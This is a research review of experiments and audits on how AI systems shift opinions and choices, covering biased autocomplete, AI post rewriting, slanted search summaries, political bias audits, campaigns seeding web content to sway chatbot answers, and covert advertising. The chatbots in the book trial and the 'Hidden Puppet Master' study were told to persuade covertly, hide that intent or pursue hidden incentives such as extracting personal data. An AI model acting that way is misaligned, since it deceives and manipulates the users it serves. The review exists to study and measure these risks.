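Williams-Ceci and colleagues addressed both gaps in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the designs. In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, and some received pro-testing suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5. Others read a fixed list of the model's arguments and then wrote without the assistant. The final survey included questions on unrelated subjects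 to disguise the purpose of the study.

People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than the control group did. The list of arguments had a weaker effect.

The other experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people who, weeks later, each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, took a liberal or a conservative side depending on the issue. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of a writer typing "In my view" and the assistant continuing that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who saw such suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the assistant's side, while the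 control group did not move. About three-quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

About 30% of people with the assistant in the testing experiment accepted none of its words, and Dolan reports that they shifted too. Comparing them with the control group is not a randomised test, because people chose whether to accept anything, but that choice probably strengthens the finding. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none in 2026 probably started further from its position than average. Williams-Ceci is more cautious, saying that seeing the suggestions "may be enough" to shift people who resist using them.

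### Self-persuasion through writing

The weaker effect of the list suggests that the arguments alone do not explain the shift. But people read the list only once, before they began writing, while they saw the suggestions repeatedly as they wrote and had them fresher in mind when they took the survey. The comparison therefore supports the idea that writing matters, but it does not separate the effect of writing from these other differences.

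People may persuade themselves by putting a view into their own words. Williams-Ceci lists three ways this might happen. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written because the mismatch is uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance). They may infer their opinion from their own text, much as an outside reader would (self-perception). Or writing about one side may make its arguments easier to recall when they answer the survey (biased scanning). The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

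Some relevant evidence comes from a classic test of cognitive dissonance, in which students write an essay against their own view. The theory predicts that they will change their minds more if they felt free to refuse. Vaidis and Sleegers (2024) led a repeat of this test across many laboratories, reported in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. According to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Investigators at University of Toulouse Detail Findings in Psychological Science* (2024), writing against one's own view shifted attitudes more than writing a neutral essay did, but feeling free to refuse made no significant difference.

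This weakens the case for cognitive dissonance. It also counts somewhat against self-perception, since an essay someone had to write is poor evidence of what they believe. Biased scanning fits the result best because it does not depend on a feeling of choice. The comparison is imperfect, because people using the assistants were writing their own opinions rather than defending an assigned position.

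Self-persuasion does not fit neatly into either of Petty and Cacioppo's routes. People rely on peripheral cues when they read inattentively, but a writer is thinking about the issue. Still, the writer is not weighing a fair sample of the arguments, because the software keeps supplying one side. Self-persuasion also differs from a debate, in which people know that an opponent is trying to change their mind.

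In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens moment by moment. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then interviewed them while replaying their sessions. Writers often stopped to judge a suggestion before they had finished their own thought. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another disliked the assistant's favourable suggestions and wrote replies to them, so the assistant still influenced which points the essay covered. People felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant offered.

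In logs from 1,291 writing sessions, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in its users' essays. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. Some of this link may run the other way, because the assistant continues whatever a person has started, so someone who begins writing about bullying will see more suggestions about bullying. This would not explain the overall difference in topics between the favourable and critical groups if people were assigned to an assistant at random, as in the 2023 experiment.

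### Warnings before and after writing

In the experiment on four issues, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people that the assistant was biased before they started writing, and told others right after they finished. Neither approach reliably reduced the shift in their opinions. "Nothing helped", Naaman told Scientific American. The experiment split 1,097 people across several conditions, so it could have missed a small benefit, but it gives no evidence that a general notice solves the problem.

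Based on the interviews, a warning may fail because it leads people to look for false or extreme suggestions, and a one-sided set of reasonable points contains few of those. The warning also does not supply the arguments the assistant leaves out. Telling people afterwards may fail because some of the reasons in the essay are now their own. Late warnings did work at first in the sleeper-effect experiments, where people had not written essays.

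Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings might work if they appeared next to each biased suggestion, but her team has not tested this. The team's existing result already poses a problem for regulation that relies on disclosure.

### Why the effect is larger than that of passing remarks

The shifts of about 0.2 SD in the 2023 experiment are roughly six times the 0.034 SD effect of eight weeks of stealth remarks. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in study design. Autocomplete users were writing about the issue and saw suggestions on it throughout, while many people in the stealth trial never received a remark. The autocomplete studies also measured opinions soon after the writing, before any effect had much time to fade.

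Attention may account for more of the gap than writing does. Velez and colleagues' slanted chatbot answers about social media produced a similar shift (0.168 SD), although participants did not write an essay. The two experiments used different questions and comparison groups, so the similarity is only suggestive. A better test would show everyone the same suggested sentences and have some people write about the issue while others write about something else.

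The autocomplete experiments show hidden influence more clearly than incidental influence. Their findings apply well to someone drafting a post about a road charge, but much less to someone who happens to mention traffic in an email arranging a meeting.

There is also no evidence yet on how long the shift lasts. In theory, attitudes that people have worked out for themselves should be fairly durable, but the effect of the slanted chatbot answers faded. Naaman told Science News that flipping an election would take only "20,000 people in Pennsylvania". For autocomplete to do that, a change in people's survey answers about a policy would have to last until polling day and then change their votes.

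Field evidence is missing too. The researchers deliberately gave their assistants a strong slant, whereas Bhat and colleagues point out that the developers of most commercial autocomplete systems claim to avoid overt political content. The experiments show what such an assistant could do, but not how often people encounter one at work or on their phones.

### AI tools that rewrite people's posts

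Some people write a post and then ask AI to improve it. LinkedIn offered such a tool for more than two years before withdrawing it in 2026. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether such tools preserve the writer's opinion. They gave nine language models human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics, with instructions to keep the original voice and meaning. Automated classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

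The models tended to push texts in the same direction. On the set of Twitter posts, Google's Gemma 3 made the wording more favourable to feminism, abortion and every other topic except atheism. The direction did not always match the opinions the models gave when asked directly. They gave positive opinions of atheism but edited posts to be less favourable to it, so a test that only asks a model for its views could miss this bias. However, software rather than readers scored the texts, and the scores might partly reflect the cheerful tone of AI writing.

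Tsirtsis and colleagues also used a mathematical model to ask what happens when many people on a social network read edited posts. In this model, each person's opinion is a mixture of their original view and the opinions they see from others. In the simplest version, everyone's posts pass through the AI, everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network. If B is the average change that one round of editing makes to people's original opinions, the eventual shift in average opinion is:

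B × (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

λ is the weight people give their original view, and m is the weight the edited text gives to the writer's opinion rather than to the AI's fixed position. Suppose the initial bias B is 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1 and m is 0.8. If λ is 0.3, average opinion eventually shifts by about 0.064, or 1.6 times the initial bias. If λ is 0.5, it shifts by about 0.033, so the network weakens the bias.

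In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, opinions eventually shifted by up to 8.9 times the initial bias when 60% of users used the AI. That figure depends on people continuing to adjust their views to the posts they read. No human participants changed their minds in this study, and the small effects of passing remarks on political attitudes suggest that many people resist changing their views.

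In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 UK adults write paragraphs on political proposals. An AI model then wrote a version based on the writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Writers edited the AI version only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own. Other people, who did not know about the AI, rated the writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales when they read the AI-assisted versions.

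Most writers said they did not want AI to make them look more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 people, warning writers about such distortions did not change how often they edited or preferred the AI text. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not reliably help either. Using a specially trained model to choose among several AI drafts cut the exaggeration by 55%, but writers then preferred the AI version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Writers like to sound clear and confident, but readers tend to see such writers as more extreme, so a company that reduces the distortion may make its product less popular.

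The rewriting can also influence people who never use the tool. In an experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.4 points more on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and undetectable where it had changed this little. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortion itself persuades. But the AI distorted weak writing more than strong writing, so part of the larger difference may exist because the original paragraphs were less persuasive.

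## AI summaries in search results and factual answers

Someone who looks up a fact usually expects information and may not suspect that an AI-written answer favours one side, whereas people who use a writing assistant know they are expressing an opinion. The influence is less incidental than that of a passing remark, because the person asked about the subject, but they may have no easy way to see the slant.

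### Slanted summaries on a search page

In April 2025, Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified foods (*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, 2025). Each issue had 12 results, shown in random order. Four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. About 400 people saw only these results. The rest also saw a 100-word AI summary that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms, placed at the top or in the middle of the page.

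Participants then rated the product or practice on three six-point scales, including one from "harmful" to "beneficial". They also said how likely they were to use it and whether they supported restricting it. The table shows how far each kind of summary moved people towards its side, compared with people who saw no summary.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits (SD) | Summary of harms (SD) |
|---|---|---|
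| Attitude | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention to use it | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Policy support | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

These effects are about 0.4 points in each direction on the attitude scale. People who searched for the same thing but saw opposite summaries would therefore end up nearly 0.8 points apart on average, even though their other results were identical.

The evidence on intentions and policy support is weaker than the evidence on attitudes. Xu and colleagues report effects on all three outcomes, but that analysis combined summaries of harms with summaries of benefits. When the two kinds were analyzed separately, only the summaries of harms reliably changed intentions and policy support. The difference between the two kinds was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that summaries of harms are more persuasive than summaries of benefits.

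Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes more than summaries in the middle, by 0.10 SD for benefits and 0.17 SD for harms. Only the difference for harms was significant on its own, and position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. The researchers attribute the result to anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first information people see.

Summaries of benefits moved attitudes more among people unfamiliar with the issue, which fits the elaboration likelihood model. Familiarity did not change how much summaries of harms moved attitudes. Among people who trusted AI more, summaries of benefits had a larger effect on attitudes and intentions, and summaries of harms had a larger effect on intentions and policy support. Participants rated their familiarity after seeing the page, so the summary may have affected those ratings.

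GPT-4o wrote the summaries using only the headlines and snippets on the page, so new information cannot explain the shifts. People also spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one. The illusory truth effect may partly explain the shifts, since a summary of benefits repeats claims that also appear in the results. The experiment had no human-written summaries, so it does not show that people gave the text extra weight because an AI wrote it.

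### Accurate answers that favour one side

The search summaries were one-sided because the researchers had told the model to make them so. Models can also have a latent bias, a slant in their ordinary answers that nobody instructed them to show. An answer can have this slant even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a dock strike closes a port for five days and wins no pay rise, but the employers recognise a union a year later. Two accurate summaries could read:

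- "The strike closed the port for five days and ended without a pay rise."
- "A year after the strike, the employers recognised the dockers' union."

Both sentences would pass a fact-check, but the first might lead a reader to conclude that strikes are costly and futile, and the second that they work. The difference comes from which facts the writer selected, so readers cannot detect it unless they already know what is missing.

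Shu and colleagues tested the effect of such differences on 1,912 Americans. Participants read about the 1919 Seattle General Strike, in which 65,000 workers walked out, and the 1968 student protests that led to university ethnic studies departments. Some read text from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write as a historian and teacher (the default version), or from a liberal or conservative point of view. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

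| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved opinions about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. The shift of 0.1 points is the same average change as if one reader in ten had moved a full point and the rest had not moved. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average reader of the default summaries was more liberal than about 56% of Wikipedia readers.

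Even this small effect is uncertain. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the default version had no reliable effect on any group. The liberal version moved all three groups, while the conservative version reliably moved only conservatives. The study compared GPT-4o's text with Wikipedia's, so it shows that GPT-4o's had a more liberal effect, but not which was closer to neutral. Shu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o tended to frame a wide range of similar events in a liberal way, even with simpler instructions, but they tested the effect on readers for only two events and one model.

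### How slanted chatbot answers are

More recent audits have measured the slant in chatbots' answers, though not its effect on readers. Researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. Participants used their own accounts to ask about the candidates, the administration and how to vote. Most earlier audits had queried models through developer interfaces, which leave out what ChatGPT has stored about a user.

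Each person asked every question twice with this memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, which were not told whether an answer was personalised, then scored each one from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). According to preliminary results in CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), memory moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 SD, or roughly a tenth of a point on this scale. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their sources and tone hardly differed.

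The 0.10 SD figure describes the slant of the text, and the effect on readers' opinions could be much smaller. Democrats received slightly more Democratic answers and Republicans slightly more Republican ones, which suggests that the slant reinforces readers' views rather than changing them. *AI Pandering* (2026) reports similar tailoring by ChatGPT and Grok in conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. That audit used AI-simulated users who had different political outlooks but never stated them.

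*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study of the September 2026 Swedish election, found little sign that models favoured a party. The researchers gave six models neutral, positive and negative versions of 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political proposals, which produced 148,302 responses. On the neutral tasks, every model's average position was closest to that of the centre-left Social Democrats, but none of the differences in distance between parties was statistically significant.

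The models differed on particular issues in ways these averages don't show. OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok did so on only nine, and took more conservative positions than the others on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), Grok scored 1.22 on a proposal to make health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other models averaged −0.03. Someone who used Grok to write about migration would encounter a slant that might not show up in a comparison with whole party programmes.

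No model wrote mostly against any proposal in the neutral version, possibly because of the wording. One neutral prompt asked for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already invites arguments in favour. Another AI model classified the responses, and the researchers had not finished checking its judgements against human ones. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) points out that the study also left out users' chat histories, which the Princeton audit found to matter.

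Audits that require a short or definite answer find far more bias. The research studio Convovo told models to name one candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's model chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* describes a Washington Post test of short answers to political questions, in which OpenAI's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers 80% of the time and Google's Gemini gave both sides over 90% of the time.

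These results are compatible with the Princeton audit, in which ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate. A forced choice can reveal a leaning that the model rarely expresses in ordinary use. The Princeton method is better for estimating what people read, but the audit covered one chatbot over a few days.

### Websites and campaigns that shape the answers

A chatbot that searches the web can also pick up a slant from the pages it finds. In October 2026, NPR reported that ChatGPT was drawing on a network of partisan websites that posed as local news outlets, while Google's products avoided promoting them (Huo, 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses about competitive House races, roughly half of those NPR tested (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds*). One of the sites,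 the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate. When NPR asked which candidates in that district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put him first and linked to the Beacon.

AI models were repeating propaganda before the midterms. In a July 2024 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ten leading models repeated narratives from a Russian influence operation 32% of the time and failed to recognise fake local papers such as the "Boston Times" as propaganda, according to Lawfare, a national security publication. Ordinary search engines can also lead people to such material. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots failed less often than search results did, so replacing a page of links with an AI answer does not necessarily expose people to more propaganda.

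Political campaigns now openly try to influence AI answers through answer engine optimisation. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's state legislature. A chatbot at first recommended his opponent, citing her focus on small businesses. After Lloyd added a question-and-answer page about himself to his website, the chatbot favoured him. This is one anecdote, and chatbot answers vary, so a proper test would repeat the question many times before and after the edit. In a separate experiment, the research company Caucus AI found that new text on Wikipedia could reach a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes.

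Some consultants propose much larger efforts. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters story, describes a pitch by the firm Visigent to Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. Visigent offered to create hundreds of policy pages for chatbots to find, buy placements on websites that chatbots often cite, and adjust the content until the chatbots' answers reflected his platform. The campaign did not respond to Reuters, so it is unclear whether it accepted. Unlike an advertisement inside a chatbot, such content reaches voters as part of what looks like the chatbot's own answer.

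Experts disagree about how well this works. Jordan Haines told Marketplace (*Candidates campaign for AI attention*, 2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control", though he has an interest in that view because he leads the team behind the tool that Lloyd used. Beth Simone Noveck, who studies AI and democracy at Northeastern University, told The New York Times that models change so unpredictably that the process is very hard to control. Influence is probably easiest in small races, where a chatbot may find little besides a candidate's own website.

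### How much these answers could matter

About half of US adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Surveys cited by CITP put the share of adults who have used AI for election information between 8% and 40%, depending on the question, and 65% report seeing AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. People are less likely to click on links when a search produces a summary, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, so many may never read a competing account.

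However, the experiments probably overstate how much a typical answer affects these readers. Participants were paid to look at the text and gave their opinions straight afterwards, whereas someone searching at home may skim a summary and forget it. The search summaries were also more one-sided than most of the answers in the Princeton and Swedish audits. Only the default history summaries had a slant nobody had requested, and their effect was 0.14 SD. Neither experiment measured how long the shifts lasted, and the effect of the slanted chatbot answers about social media was almost gone after nine weeks.

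People may also resist an AI system they believe is politically hostile. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, the conversation reduced agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points among people who received no warning about bias, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among people who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Those who read the warning also wrote more and argued back more.

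This is only limited reassurance about summaries. Most of the persuasive effect remained despite the warning, and a general notice about AI bias did not have the same effect as one that named the reader's party as the target. The warning also made people more resistant to accurate corrections, so accusations of bias can protect false beliefs as well as true ones. If chatbots lean slightly towards each user's own side, as ChatGPT did in the Princeton audit, few users will see them as hostile.

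## Advertisements inside chatbot answers

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that influence that gets little attention should work more easily in shopping than in politics, because people choose many everyday products without thinking hard. But the 1983 razor experiment showed that a cue can make people like a product more without making them more willing to buy it. Studies of chatbot advertising therefore need to measure separately whether people notice an advert, whether they like the answer that contains it, and whether it changes what they buy.

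### Chatbot advertising in late 2026

OpenAI began showing adverts to some adult ChatGPT users in the United States on 9 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By late October it offered them in more than 80 countries. Over 100,000 advertisers had used the system by then, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

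OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes the company's advertising policy. People on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan may see a labelled advert below an answer. A separate system selects the advert using the current conversation, advertisers' bids and, if the user allows it, past chats. Advertisers cannot alter the answer, and ChatGPT has no access to the advert unless the user shares it. OpenAI bans political advertising and does not place adverts near conversations about health or politics. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised not to "accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*.

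Google shows labelled adverts alongside answers in AI Mode, its conversational search. In October it extended them to ten more countries and, in the US, to follow-up questions (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). It may also put adverts in its chatbot app, Gemini. Google DeepMind is hiring a director to develop adverts that draw on several messages in a conversation (Horne, 2026, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*). Microsoft has run adverts in its chatbot, now called Copilot, since 2023. Microsoft and OpenAI both say that sponsored content should not influence answers, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a paper on how AI companies earn money. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI tools to choose the adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram.

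Under these policies, adverts are incidental exposure but not stealth persuasion, because OpenAI labels them and keeps them out of the answer. The company reported in March that adverts had not affected users' trust and that few people dismissed them. The low dismissal rate is hard to interpret, because people don't dismiss adverts they haven't noticed.

OpenAI is also testing "Sponsored Agents", which let someone who clicks an advert talk to an agent that the advertiser sponsors (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). This is closer to overt persuasion, because the user has chosen to talk to a seller's representative.

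The companies have a growing financial interest in effective adverts. ChatGPT's adverts were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). However, the main experiments test product promotion within the answer itself, which OpenAI and Microsoft say they do not do.

### Unnoticed adverts in a chatbot's replies

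In May 2026, Tang and Shin warned in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising. They based the warning on an experiment with 179 Americans, reported in *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024).

The researchers told participants that they were studying a chatbot's personality. Participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. A third used an ordinary chatbot. For the others, software inferred their interests from the conversation, picked a relevant product and had the chatbot work it into its replies, on average almost eight times per conversation. Half of those shown adverts also saw a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of any reply containing one. Each version ran on either GPT-3.5 or the more capable GPT-4o, so there were six groups of about 30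 people.

About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link said afterwards that they had not noticed it. Most people in the advertising groups (67% to 88%, depending on the group) did notice products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions rather than adverts.

GPT-4o's answers with unlabelled adverts received the highest average ratings of all six versions for credibility, helpfulness, relevance and how convincing they were. One reason may be that some participants mistook links to advertisers for sources, which would make the links a peripheral cue. Labelling the adverts lowered GPT-4o's ratings, though people still found the labelled version more helpful and credible than its answers without adverts. The groups were small, so these differences are imprecise.

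Opinions turned negative once the survey mentioned advertising. Participants called adverts in chatbot answers manipulative and intrusive, and some felt tricked. In one case, the chatbot wrote praise for the design service Canva into a cover letter for a teaching job. Only four people clicked the "Sponsored" link, but about 18 asked the chatbot about the adverts or told it to stop.

Tang and Shin write that the adverts influenced people's choices about products, but the experiment relied on what people said about themselves and did not measure purchases. For example, 21 participants said they would follow the chatbot's suggestions, but some of them may have used the version without adverts. Only seven people clicked on any link in a reply. The experiment therefore shows that people can miss an advert and still like the answer, but it does not show that the advert changes what they buy.

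### A trial in which people chose a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured choices directly by asking 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search page, and the rest talked to one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

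Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and the table shows the average. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the software promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
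| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

When the descriptions stayed neutral, moving from a search page to a chatbot did not reliably change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. That share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade, with no reliable difference among the five models. Being first in a list, the most peripheral form of promotion in the trial, therefore had much less effect than what the chatbot wrote about the books.

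The results also show that people who notice an advert do not necessarily resist it. The warning and labels doubled the detection score, but the share choosing a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so labels may help somewhat. Hiding the intention made the chatbot harder to detect but removed about half of its effect above chance, so its persuasiveness evidently did not come from secrecy. The labelled and hidden versions ran about two weeks after the others, so these comparisons are slightly weaker than those within a single experiment.

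The chatbots praised sponsored books, but the strongest predictors of people's choices were caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them. Sponsored books also got 67 more words on average when the chatbots were free to persuade openly. This pattern resembles a slanted summary, but the researchers did not vary the techniques separately, so they cannot say which ones caused the effect.

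If neglect of the alternatives is part of the problem, asking the chatbot for a format that treats the options equally might help. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 models, when gently steered by their operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. In new tests, a short request for a table cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. The tests did not include human shoppers, and users would need to suspect a problem before asking for a table.

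After choosing, people could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots created genuine conviction, since people valued the books they had been steered towards as much as others valued theirs. But most people in every group took the dollar, even though the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. The trial shows that a chatbot can redirect a choice when people care little about it and aren't spending their own money.

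When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups. It fell just as much among people who had seen the "Sponsored" labels, which suggests that they had not learned from the labels how hard the chatbot was trying to sell them those books.

### Brand names in ordinary conversations

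Evidence from everyday use is weaker on cause and effect but closer to incidental exposure. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), by two researchers at the marketing company Scrunch AI, linked volunteers' chatbot conversations to their web browsing. It compared each person's activity in the seven days after a chatbot named a brand with the same person's activity in earlier weeks, including only brands the person had not searched for or visited in the week before the chatbot named them. The study covered brands named in ordinary answers and did not look at paid promotion.

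| Activity within a week | After a recommendation (percentage points) | After a passing mention (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for the brand | +4.3 | +1.8 |
| Visiting the brand's website | +2.4 | +1.1 |
| Visiting a retailer's page for the brand | +1.0 | +0.3 |

Activity rose roughly a third to a half as much after a passing mention as after a recommendation. Competing brands missing from the same answers gained very little, so a general interest in shopping does not explain the pattern. But someone who already had a brand in mind might both ask a question that leads the chatbot to name it and look it up afterwards. Iannelli and Ai acknowledge that only a randomised experiment could rule this out. They did not observe purchases and kept the number of participants confidential. Their employer sells this kind of measurement, so it has an interest in finding that chatbot mentions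 matter.

The industry itself provides most of the evidence that adverts increase sales when they are labelled and kept separate from the chatbot's answers. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) cites a measurement firm's report of a statistically significant sales increase for one wellness brand. The result is plausible, but a company promoting its adverts has reason to pick its best examples.

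### Advice with a hidden incentive

A chatbot's advice could also benefit a company without naming a product, for example by encouraging people to spend more or share more personal data. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hidden Puppet Master* with 1,035 people in the US and UK. Participants picked an everyday question about a subject such as money, work or relationships. They rated a related belief from 0 to 100, exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o, and rated the belief again.

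In four of six groups the chatbot had a hidden incentive. The harmful incentives were to:

- make the user dependent on the chatbot,
- put productivity before well-being,
- extract personal data,
- steer the user towards spending and sponsored options, or
- promote a particular worldview.

Each had a prosocial counterpart, such as pointing out cheaper alternatives. In half of the groups, the chatbot also had a profile of the user.

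| Average movement in belief (points) | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful incentive | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Prosocial incentive | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| No hidden incentive | 3.5 | −0.5 |

Compared with a chatbot that had no incentive, chatbots with harmful hidden incentives moved users about 6 points further in the direction the chatbot was pushing without a personal profile and 11 points further with one, or roughly 0.3 to 0.5 SD. Prosocial incentives had no reliable effect, and profiles made no reliable difference for either kind of incentive.

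This does not mean that bad advice is inherently more persuasive. Shen and colleagues suggest that many people already held the prosocial beliefs, which left little room to strengthen them. The averages also combine five kinds of incentive, so they do not isolate the effect of commercial steering. The study measured beliefs straight after the conversation, and a change in belief may not lead to a purchase. For evidence on decisions, the researchers cite a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues, in which chatbots with hidden aims shifted people towards harmful options in financial and emotional dilemmas.

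### Why a book is easier to sell than a policy

In the book trial, people chose sponsored books more often when the chatbot was told to persuade them than when it described the books neutrally, a difference of 34 percentage points. In Velez and colleagues' trial, eight weeks of passing remarks raised yes/no support for a basic income by about 1 point, which could have been chance. The two outcomes aren't directly comparable, but three differences between the situations could explain much of the gap.

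Most people have an opinion about a government payment such as a basic income, but not about most of the books in a large catalogue. When several options look about equally good, a small influence can determine which one a person chooses. If a reader would rate two novels 7.0 and 6.9 out of 10, a description that adds 0.2 points to the second changes the choice. Someone who rates a basic income at 2 out of 5 and moves up by 0.05 points still opposes it. This explanation fits poorly with a finding by Iannelli and Ai, who saw no sign that chatbot mentions had more effect for lesser-known brands, although they measured how well known a brand was only by visits to its Wikipedia page.

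Timing also made the book easier to promote, because people chose it within minutes of reading the recommendation, before the effect could fade. The effect of a remark about a policy has to last until a survey or an election, and there was some sign of fading in the trial of passing remarks.

The book buyers had also asked for advice. They were reading the descriptions to choose a book, so nearly all of them received the message and had a reason to use it, unlike someone who comes across a passing political remark while planning a budget. In this respect, the book trial is more like the slanted answers about social media than the passing remarks.

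None of these studies varied the three conditions separately. Researchers could do so by having a chatbot mention a sponsored book while helping with something else, by having people wait a week before choosing, or by promoting books that people already had opinions about. They could also repeat the trial with an expensive purchase such as a laptop, where the elaboration likelihood model predicts that buyers would examine the chatbot's reasons more closely.

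## AI content in social media feeds and the 2026 US midterms

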